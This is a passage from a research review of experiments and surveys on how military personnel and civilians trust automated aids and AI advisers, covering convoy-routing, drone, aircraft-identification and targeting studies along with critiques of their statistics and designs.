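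Honest information about failures doesn't have to make people distrust a machine. But Knocton and colleagues gave participants an exact rate and told them that the setting also affected how many mines the system would detect. Participants had also already seen examples of the system getting things right and wrong. The researchers measured trust after each block of 100 trials, so the ratings don't show how the announcement affected initial trust.

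A story about a fatal accident usually omits how often such accidents happen and what the crew gained by accepting the risk. An instructor could supply both. Ebinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which a failure harmed trust less when drivers had an explanation for it, and Knocton and colleagues cite experiments in which people who knew an aid's reliability trusted it more appropriately than people who had to guess. Neither line of research used a real accident, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to a course on Patriot.

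A test of reputation would keep the aid's performance the same and vary only what people heard about its past. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the researchers told one group that their aid was highly reliable and another that it was "only reasonably reliable". But the aid was right 90 per cent of the time for the first group and 65 per cent for the second, so the effect of the description can't be separated from the effect of the performance. Kahn and colleagues' experiment at West Point came closer to varying reputation by labelling aids as tested or untested, although a lack of testing counts against a machine much less than a death does.

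Yang and colleagues' data hint that attitudes from outside the laboratory can persist through some experience with an aid. Before the trials, participants filled in a questionnaire about how readily they trusted machines in general. After adjusting for the aid's reliability, people who scored 10 points higher trusted the aid about 4.5 points more at the end of the fortieth trial. A 10-point difference in reliability was associated with a difference of about 13 points in trust. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, a difference in starting trust almost disappears after five trials. The constant bias in Akash and colleagues' model fits Yang and colleagues' result better.

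Nobody assigned these attitudes at random, though, and the questionnaire doesn't cover where they came from. A soldier who came to dislike machines because of the Patriot accidents could get the same score as a civilian who had always disliked them.

### From one machine to another

*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, describes two theories of how an operator's trust changes when one of several aids is unreliable. In component-specific trust, the operator judges each aid by its own record. In system-wide trust, the unreliable aid's errors also lower the operator's trust in the reliable ones, which researchers call contagion or the pull-down effect. In an experiment by Keller and Rice (2009) that Mator and Piper describe, errors by unreliable components lowered people's trust in reliable ones, which supports the system-wide theory.

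In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, a thesis at the University of Central Florida, Ross (2008) studied participants in a simulated search of an office building by ground robots, with two aids to help them spot critical signals. Some participants believed that the aids were two humans, others that they were two similar robots or two different ones. Participants could tell a good aid from a poor one and adjusted their trust and reliance to match, but each aid's reliability also biased how they saw and used the other.

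Both the size and the direction of this bias depended on what people thought the aids were. A poor aid may therefore sometimes make its partner look better by comparison rather than worse. Ross also found that participants were less likely to accept advice from a human teammate who had just made an obvious mistake than from a robot that had made the same one, the opposite of what algorithm aversion would lead us to expect.

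The closest military test involved 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues had each pilot fly six missions with four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the missions, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error, after which an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilots chose one drone to attack a ground target and rated their trust in all four.

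*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, though they found it more mentally demanding to work with. The researchers gave the drones two different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, in case this helped pilots distinguish between them, but it had no detectable effect. Lyons told Dolan that he had found no evidence of distrust spreading between similar technologies, but that the sample was small and others needed to repeat the study.

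With 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Dolan plausibly suggests that experience helped the pilots tell the drones apart, but no novices flew the same missions for comparison. The students in earlier experiments did different tasks and faced different kinds of error. The fault in the pilots' missions was mild, and the pilots could see which drone had it.

If distrust doesn't spread between near-identical drones in one formation, it seems less likely to spread from a missile system to a route planner. This argument applies only when operators have seen each system perform. The pilots watched every drone, so they didn't need to judge one by the others. A sergeant who has never seen the planner work can judge it only by the kind of system it is. Spillover may therefore be strongest before first use, but the drone experiment measured trust only after each mission.

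### Army operators in the laboratory

Wilson and colleagues wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust among the soldiers who operate the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. They were concerned about disuse, in which operators reject reliable automation. For example, they say Army operators land Shadow by hand, which involves a complicated checklist and more room for error, instead of using its highly reliable automatic landing.

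Twenty-two operators took part, all sergeants or staff sergeants, with about six years' experience on average. Each spent an hour in the Army's simulator looking for an important target in a crowded civilian area. Meanwhile, a new automated system reported enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to check whether each one was there. The system was 90 per cent accurate for half the operators and 70 per cent for the other half. The two groups had similar attitudes to automation beforehand.

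Based on past research, Wilson and colleagues expected a large difference in trust between the groups, with a d of 1.0. They found a difference below 0.2, and neither of their two trust questionnaires showed a clear difference. Operators with the better system did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure, but two questions among many are weak evidence that the manipulation worked. The pandemic also stopped the team from reaching the 34 operators it had planned for. With only 11 people in each group, the true difference could be about 0.8 higher or lower than the estimate.

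Fatigue may have affected the result. The operators came to the laboratory in the evening, after workdays of more than 12 hours. The gap in trust between the accurate and the inaccurate system was largest among the most tired operators and almost absent among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues conclude that tired operators pay more attention to how accurate a system is, but their analysis divided 22 people into six groups, an average of fewer than four per group.

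Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 aviators at the same Army laboratory for *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. On average, the aviators were 39 years old and had flown nearly 2,200 hours. They handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources, and could hand any of them to automation. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two, and each trial lasted about five minutes. The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability.

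Aviators with a more favourable general attitude to automation reported more trust in this system, but neither attitude nor reported trust predicted how much they used it. They accepted more prompts to switch the automation on when they felt busier, and handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks. So even if the Patriot accidents had lowered these aviators' trust, they might not have used the automation any less.

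These aviators had some reason to keep using the automation when it was only 70 per cent reliable, though ignoring the difference between 70 and 90 per cent may seem like poor calibration. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough for busy people. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled study of earlier results) by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation starts to help performance at about 70 per cent reliability. The aviators' scores improved when they used the automation more.

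The two Army studies provide little evidence about whether operators remember old accidents, because neither varied or measured what operators knew of them. They do suggest that any effect of such memories on trust would be hard to detect. Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which a robot's performance influenced trust more than the user's expertise, past experience or personality did. If an hour with a noticeably worse aid barely changed operators' trust ratings, a study of about 20 people would have little chance of detecting the influence of a story about a different machine.

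### Students, minutes and small stakes

Fifty-two of the participants in these experiments were fighter pilots or Army operators, and their results differed from those of the students and volunteers. The pilots did not show the spillover that Keller and Rice found, and Wilson and colleagues' operators did not show the expected response to reliability. Experience could explain both results, because an operator with hundreds of hours of experience has more evidence that a new failure would have to outweigh. Small samples could explain them equally well, because they make any effect harder to detect.

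The experiments were also short. Most of Yang and colleagues' participants finished their 40 trials in about nine minutes, while the drone operators' session lasted an hour. The drivers who trusted their car again within minutes hadn't spent years hearing other people complain about it.

No one in these experiments was in danger, although Lee and See's definition of trust requires some vulnerability. Yang and colleagues paid a performance bonus of one to five dollars. Ebinger and colleagues tried harder to make people feel at risk. On one drive, they added heavy rain and slight swerves and told drivers that half of their fee depended on how well they drove, although everyone later received the full amount. Trust averaged 3.8 out of 7 on that drive, compared with 5.7 on a sunny one, and drivers took over the controls 3.3 times on average, compared with 1.3.

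That is proportionally about as large as the loss of trust after a hard swerve. Part of it must come from the slight swerves, which were a sign of both poor performance and danger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of perceived risk from that of the automation's record.

Laboratory participants also keep seeing the aid's results because the experiment requires it, while the sergeant can leave her planner switched off. Recovery times measured in simulators are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long her trust would take to recover.

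## Experiments comparing military personnel with civilians and novices with veterans

Wilson and colleagues tested only drone operators, and Lyons tested only fighter pilots, so their results can't show whether service members trust automation less than civilians do. A few researchers have given soldiers and civilians the same task, or compared beginners with experienced crews.

### A convoy with two advisers

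*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) cites the 2002 mid-air collision of a Russian airliner and a cargo plane as a reason to study what people do when a machine and a person disagree. Automatic equipment had told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller who told them to descend.

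In one experiment, 126 students at North Carolina State University had to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computerized map showed enemy territory and the places where roadside bombs had been found. It favoured the route with the fewest bomb sites and the least enemy territory beside it. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route. Neither the map nor the officer favoured the third. After choosing, the students rated the risk of the situation, their workload and their trust in the map and in the officer.

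Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who saw more risk trusted the officer more, and students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less. Neither risk nor workload clearly affected which route they took.

Lyons had found the opposite in an earlier experiment with Stokes, also using the convoy task, in which people relied more on the automated tool when the situation was riskier. Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, suggest that differences between the participants could explain the conflicting results. Lyons and Stokes tested 40 people at an air base. Their average age was 36, and 40 per cent were military. But the methods also differed. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk themselves, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked students how much risk they perceived.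 Pearson and colleagues also doubt that the human adviser in the earlier experiment gave consistent advice across trials.

### Soldiers who took the third route

In *Leading the Convoy*, 29 special operations members attending an education programme at a US Army base did the task. The 126 students they were compared with appear to be the ones Pearson and colleagues tested, because their number, average age and average rating of risk all match.

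The soldiers were more likely than the students to take the route that neither adviser recommended (p = .011). This difference narrowly met the threshold of .0125, which the researchers had made stricter than usual because they ran three tests. The soldiers followed the map less often than the students did, but that difference was not significant (p = .11). The two groups followed the officer about equally often (p = .7).

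The abstract also gives a chi-square of .028 for the overall difference, but this number is almost certainly a p-value, which would correspond to a chi-square of about 7.2. Chi-square measures how far the groups' choices diverge, and a value as small as .028 would mean that soldiers and students chose almost identically, when they clearly differed in their use of the third route.

With 29 soldiers, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference in the use of the map. If between 40 and 50 per cent of students followed it, the researchers would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference at their significance threshold only if the soldiers' true rate was roughly 30 percentage points lower. The abstract reports no percentages, but its test statistic implies that the soldiers' rate was about 16 points lower. The data are compatible with anything from slightly higher use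 among soldiers to use about 35 points lower. The experiment therefore does not establish that soldiers relied less on the automated tool than students did, and it gives little reason to think that the two groups relied on it equally.

Choosing the third route isn't necessarily a sign of distrust either. The map marked hazards, and people had to work out from them which route looked best. Pearson and colleagues concede that this was not true automation. An experienced soldier could believe every mark on the map and still prefer a different route, perhaps because she considered something the map left out. The abstract reports no trust ratings that could settle the matter.

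The soldiers also saw the situation differently. They rated its risk at 3.14 on average, compared with 4.52 among students, and their workload at 32 compared with 46. Both differences are large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. (Pearson and colleagues describe the risk question as having five points, but the students' average and spread are impossible on such a scale. It probably had seven.)

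Workload doesn't explain well why the soldiers used the map less. Students with a lighter workload trusted the map more, so the soldiers' lighter workload should have made them trust it more too. Perceived risk is a more plausible explanation. If people rely on the automated tool when they see danger, as Lyons and Stokes found, soldiers who saw less danger would rely on it less.

Age and expertise are equally plausible explanations. The soldiers were 38 on average and the students 19, and the soldiers had specialised training. Statistical adjustment can't separate military experience from age when almost everyone in one group is older than almost everyone in the other. Adding a group of civilian transport planners in their late thirties would have helped, as would adding a group of new recruits. Special operations members are also unusual among soldiers. If their units select people for independent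 judgement, these members might reject both advisers more often than other soldiers would.

### West Point cadets and civilians of the same age

Kahn and colleagues largely removed the difference in age. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The average age was just under 23 for the cadets and 22 for the civilians. The cadets took part in May 2025, while the civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022.

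Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They first practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the remaining rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft.

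| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of wrong-advice rounds, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer after advice from an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
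| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, both before and after adjustment. Across all the easier AI rounds, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In the 870 rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for age, sex, practice score, knowledge and experience of AI, and trust in it. The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they exclude the rounds with right advice, which were about half of the total.

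The reported percentages have cadets and civilians rejecting right advice equally often, but we can learn very little about algorithm aversion from them because the underlying counts appear to include rounds in which there was nothing to reject. About half of the cadets' 516 easier AI rounds, or roughly 258, would have had right advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. If the cadets did about as well as they had in practice, they would have disagreed with right advice only about 60 times. In that case, the cadet must already have had the right answer and kept it in most of the 229 rounds. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

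Confidence may also explain part of the difference in automation bias. The civilians got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, about the same as chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser, even one of unknown quality. The cadets, at 77 per cent, had more reason to stick with their own answers. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough idea of a person's skill.

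On the other hand, wrong advice can mislead only people who begin with the right answer. The cadets were more skilled, so they probably began with it more often and had more chances to be misled, yet they gave it up less often. Their advantage over the civilians may therefore be larger than the adjusted rates indicate.

The cadets changed their answers about as often for the AI (6.5 per cent of rounds) as for the human analyst (6.1 per cent), so these results do not show that they distrusted machines in particular. The civilians also responded similarly to the two advisers, but changed their answers more often for both (12.1 per cent for the AI and 11.1 per cent for the human). The simplest description is that the cadets were less willing to change their minds, whoever was advising them.

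That reluctance was useful in this experiment because the advice was right only half the time, so ignoring it didn't reduce accuracy on average. With an aid that was right 95 per cent of the time, the same habit would have hurt accuracy. Cadets didn't know how reliable their adviser was, so their low rate of automation bias is weaker evidence of well-calibrated trust than it appears.

### Similar trust scores and different opinions

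The average trust score was 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, a difference of only about 0.15 standard deviations. This is the experiment's most direct comparison of the two groups' stated trust, and it doesn't support the idea that future officers trust AI less. After adjustment, trust scores also didn't predict who followed wrong advice from the AI. However, people answered the trust questions after the ten rounds, so the scores aren't a pure measure of initial trust. The questions were also about AI in general, not the adviser in the task.

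Groups with similar averages can still hold different opinions. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement with each statement about AI (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed). On the claim that AI is more accurate than people, net agreement was 27 points among civilians and minus 7 among cadets. Cadets also worried more about the dangers of AI, with net agreement of 36 points, compared with 16 among civilians. But cadets were much less likely to call AI sinister, and more of them found it exciting and saw beneficial uses for it.

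The cadets' doubts about accuracy come closest to the wariness that past failures might produce. Someone who knows that machines have misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles might well deny that AI is more accurate than people, but so might someone who has spent two years using chatbots that invent facts. The civilian survey took place in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, while the cadets answered in 2025.

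Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is a reasonable defence of comparing the groups on aircraft identification, but it is less convincing for opinions about AI, which people could have changed without learning how AI works. The groups also differed in nationality, since the civilians came from countries including China, Japan, France and Russia as well as the United States. Women made up 57 per cent of the civilians and 28 per cent of the cadets.

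Cadets' training is another explanation. They scored almost twice as high as civilians on two quiz questions about AI, and 59 per cent of them had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz suggested that training could reduce automation bias in the armed forces, but added that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment didn't compare cadets who had received the training with cadets who hadn't.

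Cadets have basic military training and will become officers, but most have not commanded a unit or relied on a weapon system in combat. The average participant was born around 2002 and was a baby when Patriot shot down allied aircraft. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and mid- or late-career officers, which would better test the effect of experience.

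### What cadets did with a stated track record

The descriptions of the adviser are more relevant to the effect of reputation. In some rounds, participants read that the AI or the analyst had "undergone extensive testing and training" to identify aircraft under these conditions, and in others that it was still going through both. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

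The full sample of 9,000 adults did respond to the description, so we shouldn't conclude that civilians in general ignore such information. The percentages also combine human and AI advisers. They are better for comparing conditions than as absolute rates, because a summary table in the same paper gives overall rates of changed answers about twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians.

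Cadets thus relied less on an adviser because of what they had read about its past, before they had any experience of it. This is closely related evidence for the idea that a bad reputation lowers initial reliance. A new Patriot operator who learns about the shoot-downs before her first shift is in a somewhat similar position.

However, a gap in testing is much weaker evidence against a system than a shoot-down. The cadets also read about the same adviser they were going to use, so the experiment can't show whether one system's record would have lowered their trust in another, as Patriot's might lower the sergeant's trust in her route planner.

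### Cadets, students and older adults judge everyday devices

About ten years earlier, Pak and colleagues had surveyed 53 West Point cadets, 59 civilian students and 36 adults with an average age of 70. Each person read 16 stories about technology in banking, health, transport and consumer electronics. The device worked in half of the stories. Half of the devices, such as a weather radio that warned of storms, provided information. The others, such as a pacemaker that adjusted itself to the patient's activity, made a decision or acted. In one story where the device failed, a rancher's weather radio sounded an alarm for a storm over 500 miles away.

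Pak and colleagues expected cadets to have more trust and to lose less of it when a device failed. Overall, the two groups' trust didn't differ significantly. The averages for particular kinds of device, on the 1-to-7 scale, were very different.

| Kind of device | Cadets | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Unreliable | 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Provides information | 5.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
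| Decides or acts | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Students trusted the reliable devices much more than the unreliable ones. Cadets' trust did not differ significantly between the two, which Pak and colleagues attribute to a military culture that requires people to trust authority and teammates. If so, military culture would make failures matter less to a service member's trust, the opposite of what we would expect if failures caused lasting wariness. Cadets' trust did depend on what a device was for. Compared with students, they put more trust in devices that provide information and less in devices that decide or act.

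Pak and colleagues' explanation for this second result is related to past failures. They suggest that cadets may distrust automation that makes decisions because they have used combat training systems in which errors have grave consequences. The cadets gave their lowest ratings, averaging 2.7, to health devices that act by themselves, where an error could kill the patient.

This wariness would be narrow, an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. It might matter for the route planner, which recommends a road but leaves the decision to the sergeant. Across all the transport stories, cadets reported slightly less trust than students, with average ratings of 4.6 and 5.0, and the difference was statistically significant.

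The explanation is speculative, however. Pak and colleagues didn't ask cadets which systems they had used or which failures they knew about, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure the characteristics they use to explain the differences. The cadets were 19 or 20 on average, so few can have had long experience with combat systems. A separate questionnaire on complacency about common automation, such as cash machines, found no difference between the groups.

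The two groups' average ratings are also oddly close to mirror images of each other. The students' ratings differ by 2.1 points according to reliability and hardly at all according to whether the device decides, while the cadets' differ by 2.3 points according to whether the device decides and only slightly according to reliability. That could be a real difference between the groups, but it would also happen if somebody had accidentally swapped the labels for the two factors in one group's data. The paper does have a smaller inconsistency of this kind, because its table of examples lists the pacemaker as less reliable and the weather radio as more reliable, while the stories in the text have them the other way round. This doesn't show that anyone mislabelled the ratings, but it would be worth running another survey or checking the original data before building a theory of military trust on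 this result.

Even taken at face value, Pak's finding that cadets appear insensitive to reliability is hard to reconcile with Kahn's later West Point experiment, in which cadets paid attention to an adviser's testing and civilians of the same age did not. The tasks may explain the difference, since Pak's cadets rated a fictional character's pacemaker, while Kahn's decided whether to change their own answers. Cadets' education in AI may also have changed in the decade between the studies.

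### Student and operational aircrew

Comparing people within one armed force removes the difference between soldiers and civilians and leaves the effect of experience. Marchand and colleagues tested 37 French student military pilots, aged 24 on average, and 37 pilots and navigators from operational fighter squadrons, aged 38 on average. All were men, and the experienced aircrew had all flown real missions in support of ground troops.

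Participants imagined that they were flying an attack close to friendly forces. A ground controller and an autonomous AI drone each sent a satellite image of a different place that fitted the target's description. Participants had five seconds to choose between the images. Before each choice, they saw each source's stated reliability, which was 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. Each participant made 64 choices, covering every combination of reliabilities.

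The researchers designed the images so that neither was a better match for the target. Participants could judge the advisers' reliability only from the stated percentages and a gauge, not from the advisers' performance. This experiment comes closer than the others in this section to isolating trust before use.

Both groups usually chose the adviser with the higher stated reliability. When the human controller had the higher figure, experienced aircrew chose him 89 per cent of the time and students 76 per cent. When the AI had the higher figure, experienced aircrew chose it 72 per cent of the time and students 63 per cent. Across both situations combined, experienced aircrew followed the stated reliability more closely than students did (p < .05), but the difference was statistically clear only when the human was more reliable.

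When the two advisers were equally reliable, experienced aircrew chose the controller over the AI 71 per cent of the time, although Marchand and colleagues had predicted that older, more experienced people would favour the AI. Students chose the controller 60 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split. The 11-percentage-point gap between the groups was not significant either (p = .08), and the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a gap of about 23 points.

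This is weak evidence that veterans might favour people over machines more than novices do, though it is the best these experiments offer. When one adviser was more reliable than the other, both groups followed the better one more readily if he was human, and this preference wasn't significantly stronger among experienced aircrew than among students. When the AI was the better adviser, the experienced men still chose it nearly three times out of four.

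A preference for the controller may also reflect trust in controllers instead of distrust of AI. Experienced aircrew have worked with ground controllers on real missions, and an autonomous targeting drone was probably unfamiliar to them. Participants had to choose one adviser or the other, so greater trust in the human would produce the same choices as less trust in the machine. Marchand and colleagues also point out that men who had flown such missions might have perceived more risk in the scenario. As in the convoy comparison, the groups differed in age as well as experience.

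The experiment suggests that experienced crews can make sensible use of a system's record when it is given as a percentage, which accident stories seldom include. Marchand and colleagues' aircrew might have relied less on the drone if they had read about one of its mistakes instead of reading that it was 90 per cent reliable.

### When experience increases the use of automation

Victor Riley, an engineering psychologist, compared 34 professional pilots with 30 students. Both groups classified characters on a screen while doing a second, distracting task, and could hand the classification to an automated aid whose reliability changed. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of research on trust, reports that the pilots used the aid more than the students did. The two groups responded similarly when its reliability changed. The comparison of pilots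 and students that Lee and See cite is probably this same study, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence.

Israelsen suggests that the pilots carried over trust from systems they had used before, which would be a positive spillover. This fits the Beta model, because if pilots count their many uneventful flights with automation as well as the crashes they hear about, the flights could easily outweigh the crashes.

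Israelsen's survey doesn't specify whether Riley's pilots were military or civilian, so the result concerns experience with automation more than military service. It also concerns reliance, not trust, and students and pilots may have differed in their willingness to delegate a tedious job. Riley found that use depended heavily on individual traits. Parasuraman and Riley later concluded that large individual differences make the use of automation hard to predict, so a group average is a poor guide to what a particular pilot will do.

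Riley's pilots had a different alternative to automation from the special operations members who rejected both advisers and the French aircrew who preferred the controller, so these results do not necessarily conflict. Pilots know no more than students about classifying characters on a screen, so their experience made them familiar with automation but no more confident in doing the task themselves. Special operations members choosing a convoy route can draw on professional judgement that a 19-year-old student lacks. The French aircrew could turn to a kind of colleague they already knew.

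In Lee and Moray's second equation, use of automation depends on the gap between trust and self-confidence. If that is right, military experience could increase reliance on one aid and decrease it on another without changing the person's trust in automation. To find out whether veterans distrust machines, researchers would also need to measure participants' confidence in doing the task themselves, and ideally include a task at which veterans have no advantage.

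### Knowledge of past failures remains unmeasured

None of these comparisons reports measuring what participants knew about earlier automation failures. The convoy studies asked about risk and workload. Kahn and colleagues asked where people had heard about AI, what they knew about how it works and which applications they had used, but someone could score highly on all three without having heard of the Patriot shoot-downs. Pak and colleagues measured complacency. Marchand and colleagues suggest that experienced aircrew differ because they first encountered automation before 2000, but they inferred this from the men's ages.

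We therefore can't attribute any of the differences to memories of accidents, and the similar trust scores in the West Point experiment don't prove that such memories have no effect.

Researchers could modify that experiment slightly by telling a random half of the participants, before the aircraft task, that an earlier version of the AI had once misidentified a friendly aircraft, and giving the other half a neutral fact of similar length. They could test soldiers and civilians of the same age and nationality in the same month. For some participants, the misidentification could involve an unrelated system, to test whether one system's failure affects trust in another. After the task, all participants could list the military accidents they had heard of, so that the researchers could check whether service members already knew more about such failures.

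## Surveys and scenario experiments among service members: risk and stakes

An officer may reject an automated aid's advice because a mistake would kill people, without thinking about how earlier machines failed. Researchers have tested how danger affects trust by putting service members into imagined or simulated combat and varying what could go wrong. None of the studies included civilians, so they can't compare the two groups, but they can show whether risk alone could make soldiers wary of automation.

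### How danger affects the choice of an adviser

The stakes of a decision are the harm a mistake would cause. They are higher if the sergeant's convoy carries wounded soldiers instead of tinned food. Perceived risk also depends on how likely she thinks an ambush is, and two sergeants looking at the same map can disagree about that. In the convoy experiment, for example, the special operations members saw less risk than the students did.

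Higher stakes don't automatically count against a machine. Suppose a sergeant expects route-planning software to pick a safe road 90 times in 100 and a lieutenant to do so 92 times. If a bad road means an hour's delay, she will probably ask whichever is quicker. If it means deaths, the software's two extra mistakes per 100 choices are a good reason to ask the lieutenant. But if she expected the same from both, higher stakes would give her no reason to prefer either, although she might check both more carefully.

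Perceived risk has a similar effect, but it varies between people who face the same stakes. Higher perceived risk makes good advice more valuable, so it should push each person towards the adviser they already think is better. That could be one reason why greater danger was associated with more reliance on the tool in Lyons and Stokes's convoy experiment, but with more trust in the human officer in Pearson and colleagues' version.

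Risk tolerance matters when one option is less certain than the other. Suppose the sergeant knows from experience that 15 of her own routes in 100 go wrong. The planner is new, and she thinks it equally likely that 1 or 25 of its routes in 100 will go wrong. That averages to 13, slightly better than her own record, but using the planner for a whole season is a gamble. A commander who tolerates risk might use it anyway, while a cautious one would stick with the sergeant's routes.

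If the planner instead has the long record of 15 bad routes in 100, and the sergeant has an untested idea about back roads, the commander who tolerates risk might let her override the machine. Tolerating risk can therefore increase reliance on an unproven aid and reduce reliance on a proven one. Even if we knew that soldiers accept more danger than civilians, we couldn't infer from that which group relies more on automation.

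### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, more than eight times the number Kahn and colleagues tested at West Point. A team from the University of Haifa and Georgia Tech built a system with the same interface and functions as a real AI system for military targeting. Participants then judged possible strikes using intelligence from either the AI or human analysts.

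The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes two possible outcomes in its research plan. Participants might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and because it was unclear who would be accountable for its mistakes.

Participants preferred the analysts to the AI. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. According to a reader's summary below the post, participants in the second experiment saw three pieces of the source data.

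The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and there can be "strong evidence" of a small difference. If each experiment had about a thousand participants and half of them saw the AI's recommendations, the researchers could reliably have detected a gap of about nine percentage points in how often people approved a strike. Several decisions from each person would have let them detect a smaller gap.

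Officers can also show algorithm aversion while approving most of the algorithm's recommendations. In a hypothetical case, they might approve 90 per cent of the targets recommended by analysts and 80 per cent of those recommended by the AI. The experiments therefore don't rule out the uncritical approval that Israeli officers have described to journalists.

*From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises an investigation that the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of them recalled spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding only "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that a person's inclusion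 in it was not enough to make an attack lawful.

In a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, one of the *Black Box Warfare* researchers complains that people often make claims about automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence. The complaint is fair, and six officers are a small, self-selected group. But the experiments can't show what happens in a busy targeting unit either. An officer with a queue of targets, a superior waiting and rules that already permit the expected civilian deaths may approve in seconds what she would question in a study. One reader of Schneier's post also wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

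The abstract links the aversion to people's predispositions, the stakes and the information on the screen. Neither it nor the research plan mentions past failures as a reason. However, the investigation's sources also described an internal assessment in which about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. Participants who had heard that figure would have had Lavender's past errors in mind, even if nobody asked about them.

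The effect of the explanations fits the idea that people are wary of advice they can't check. It doesn't rule out the influence of past automation failures, because seeing the sources might also reassure someone who remembers an earlier system's unexplained mistakes.

### Ground controllers who preferred manned aircraft

In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 American joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them with targets (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). They asked respondents whether they would rather have a manned aircraft or an armed drone in various situations.

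When both the aircrew and the troops on the ground were in great danger, 63 per cent preferred a manned aircraft, according to the researchers' first article, as quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a figure of almost 90 per cent for scenarios in which the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. Controllers whom Macdonald and Schneider interviewed chose one manned A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

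Among the reasons, the two researchers emphasise commitment. Respondents wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who shared some of their danger and would do everything possible to help. Some also worried about friendly fire from drones.

Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that a drone can do the job, and trust as willingness to use it. Their "trust" is closer to intended reliance than to trust as Lee and See define it. The survey is only indirectly about automation, because people fly these drones by remote control. Anderson and colleagues point out that a controller who talks to the crew of a Reaper, a large armed drone, is working with humans, just as he would be with a fighter pilot.

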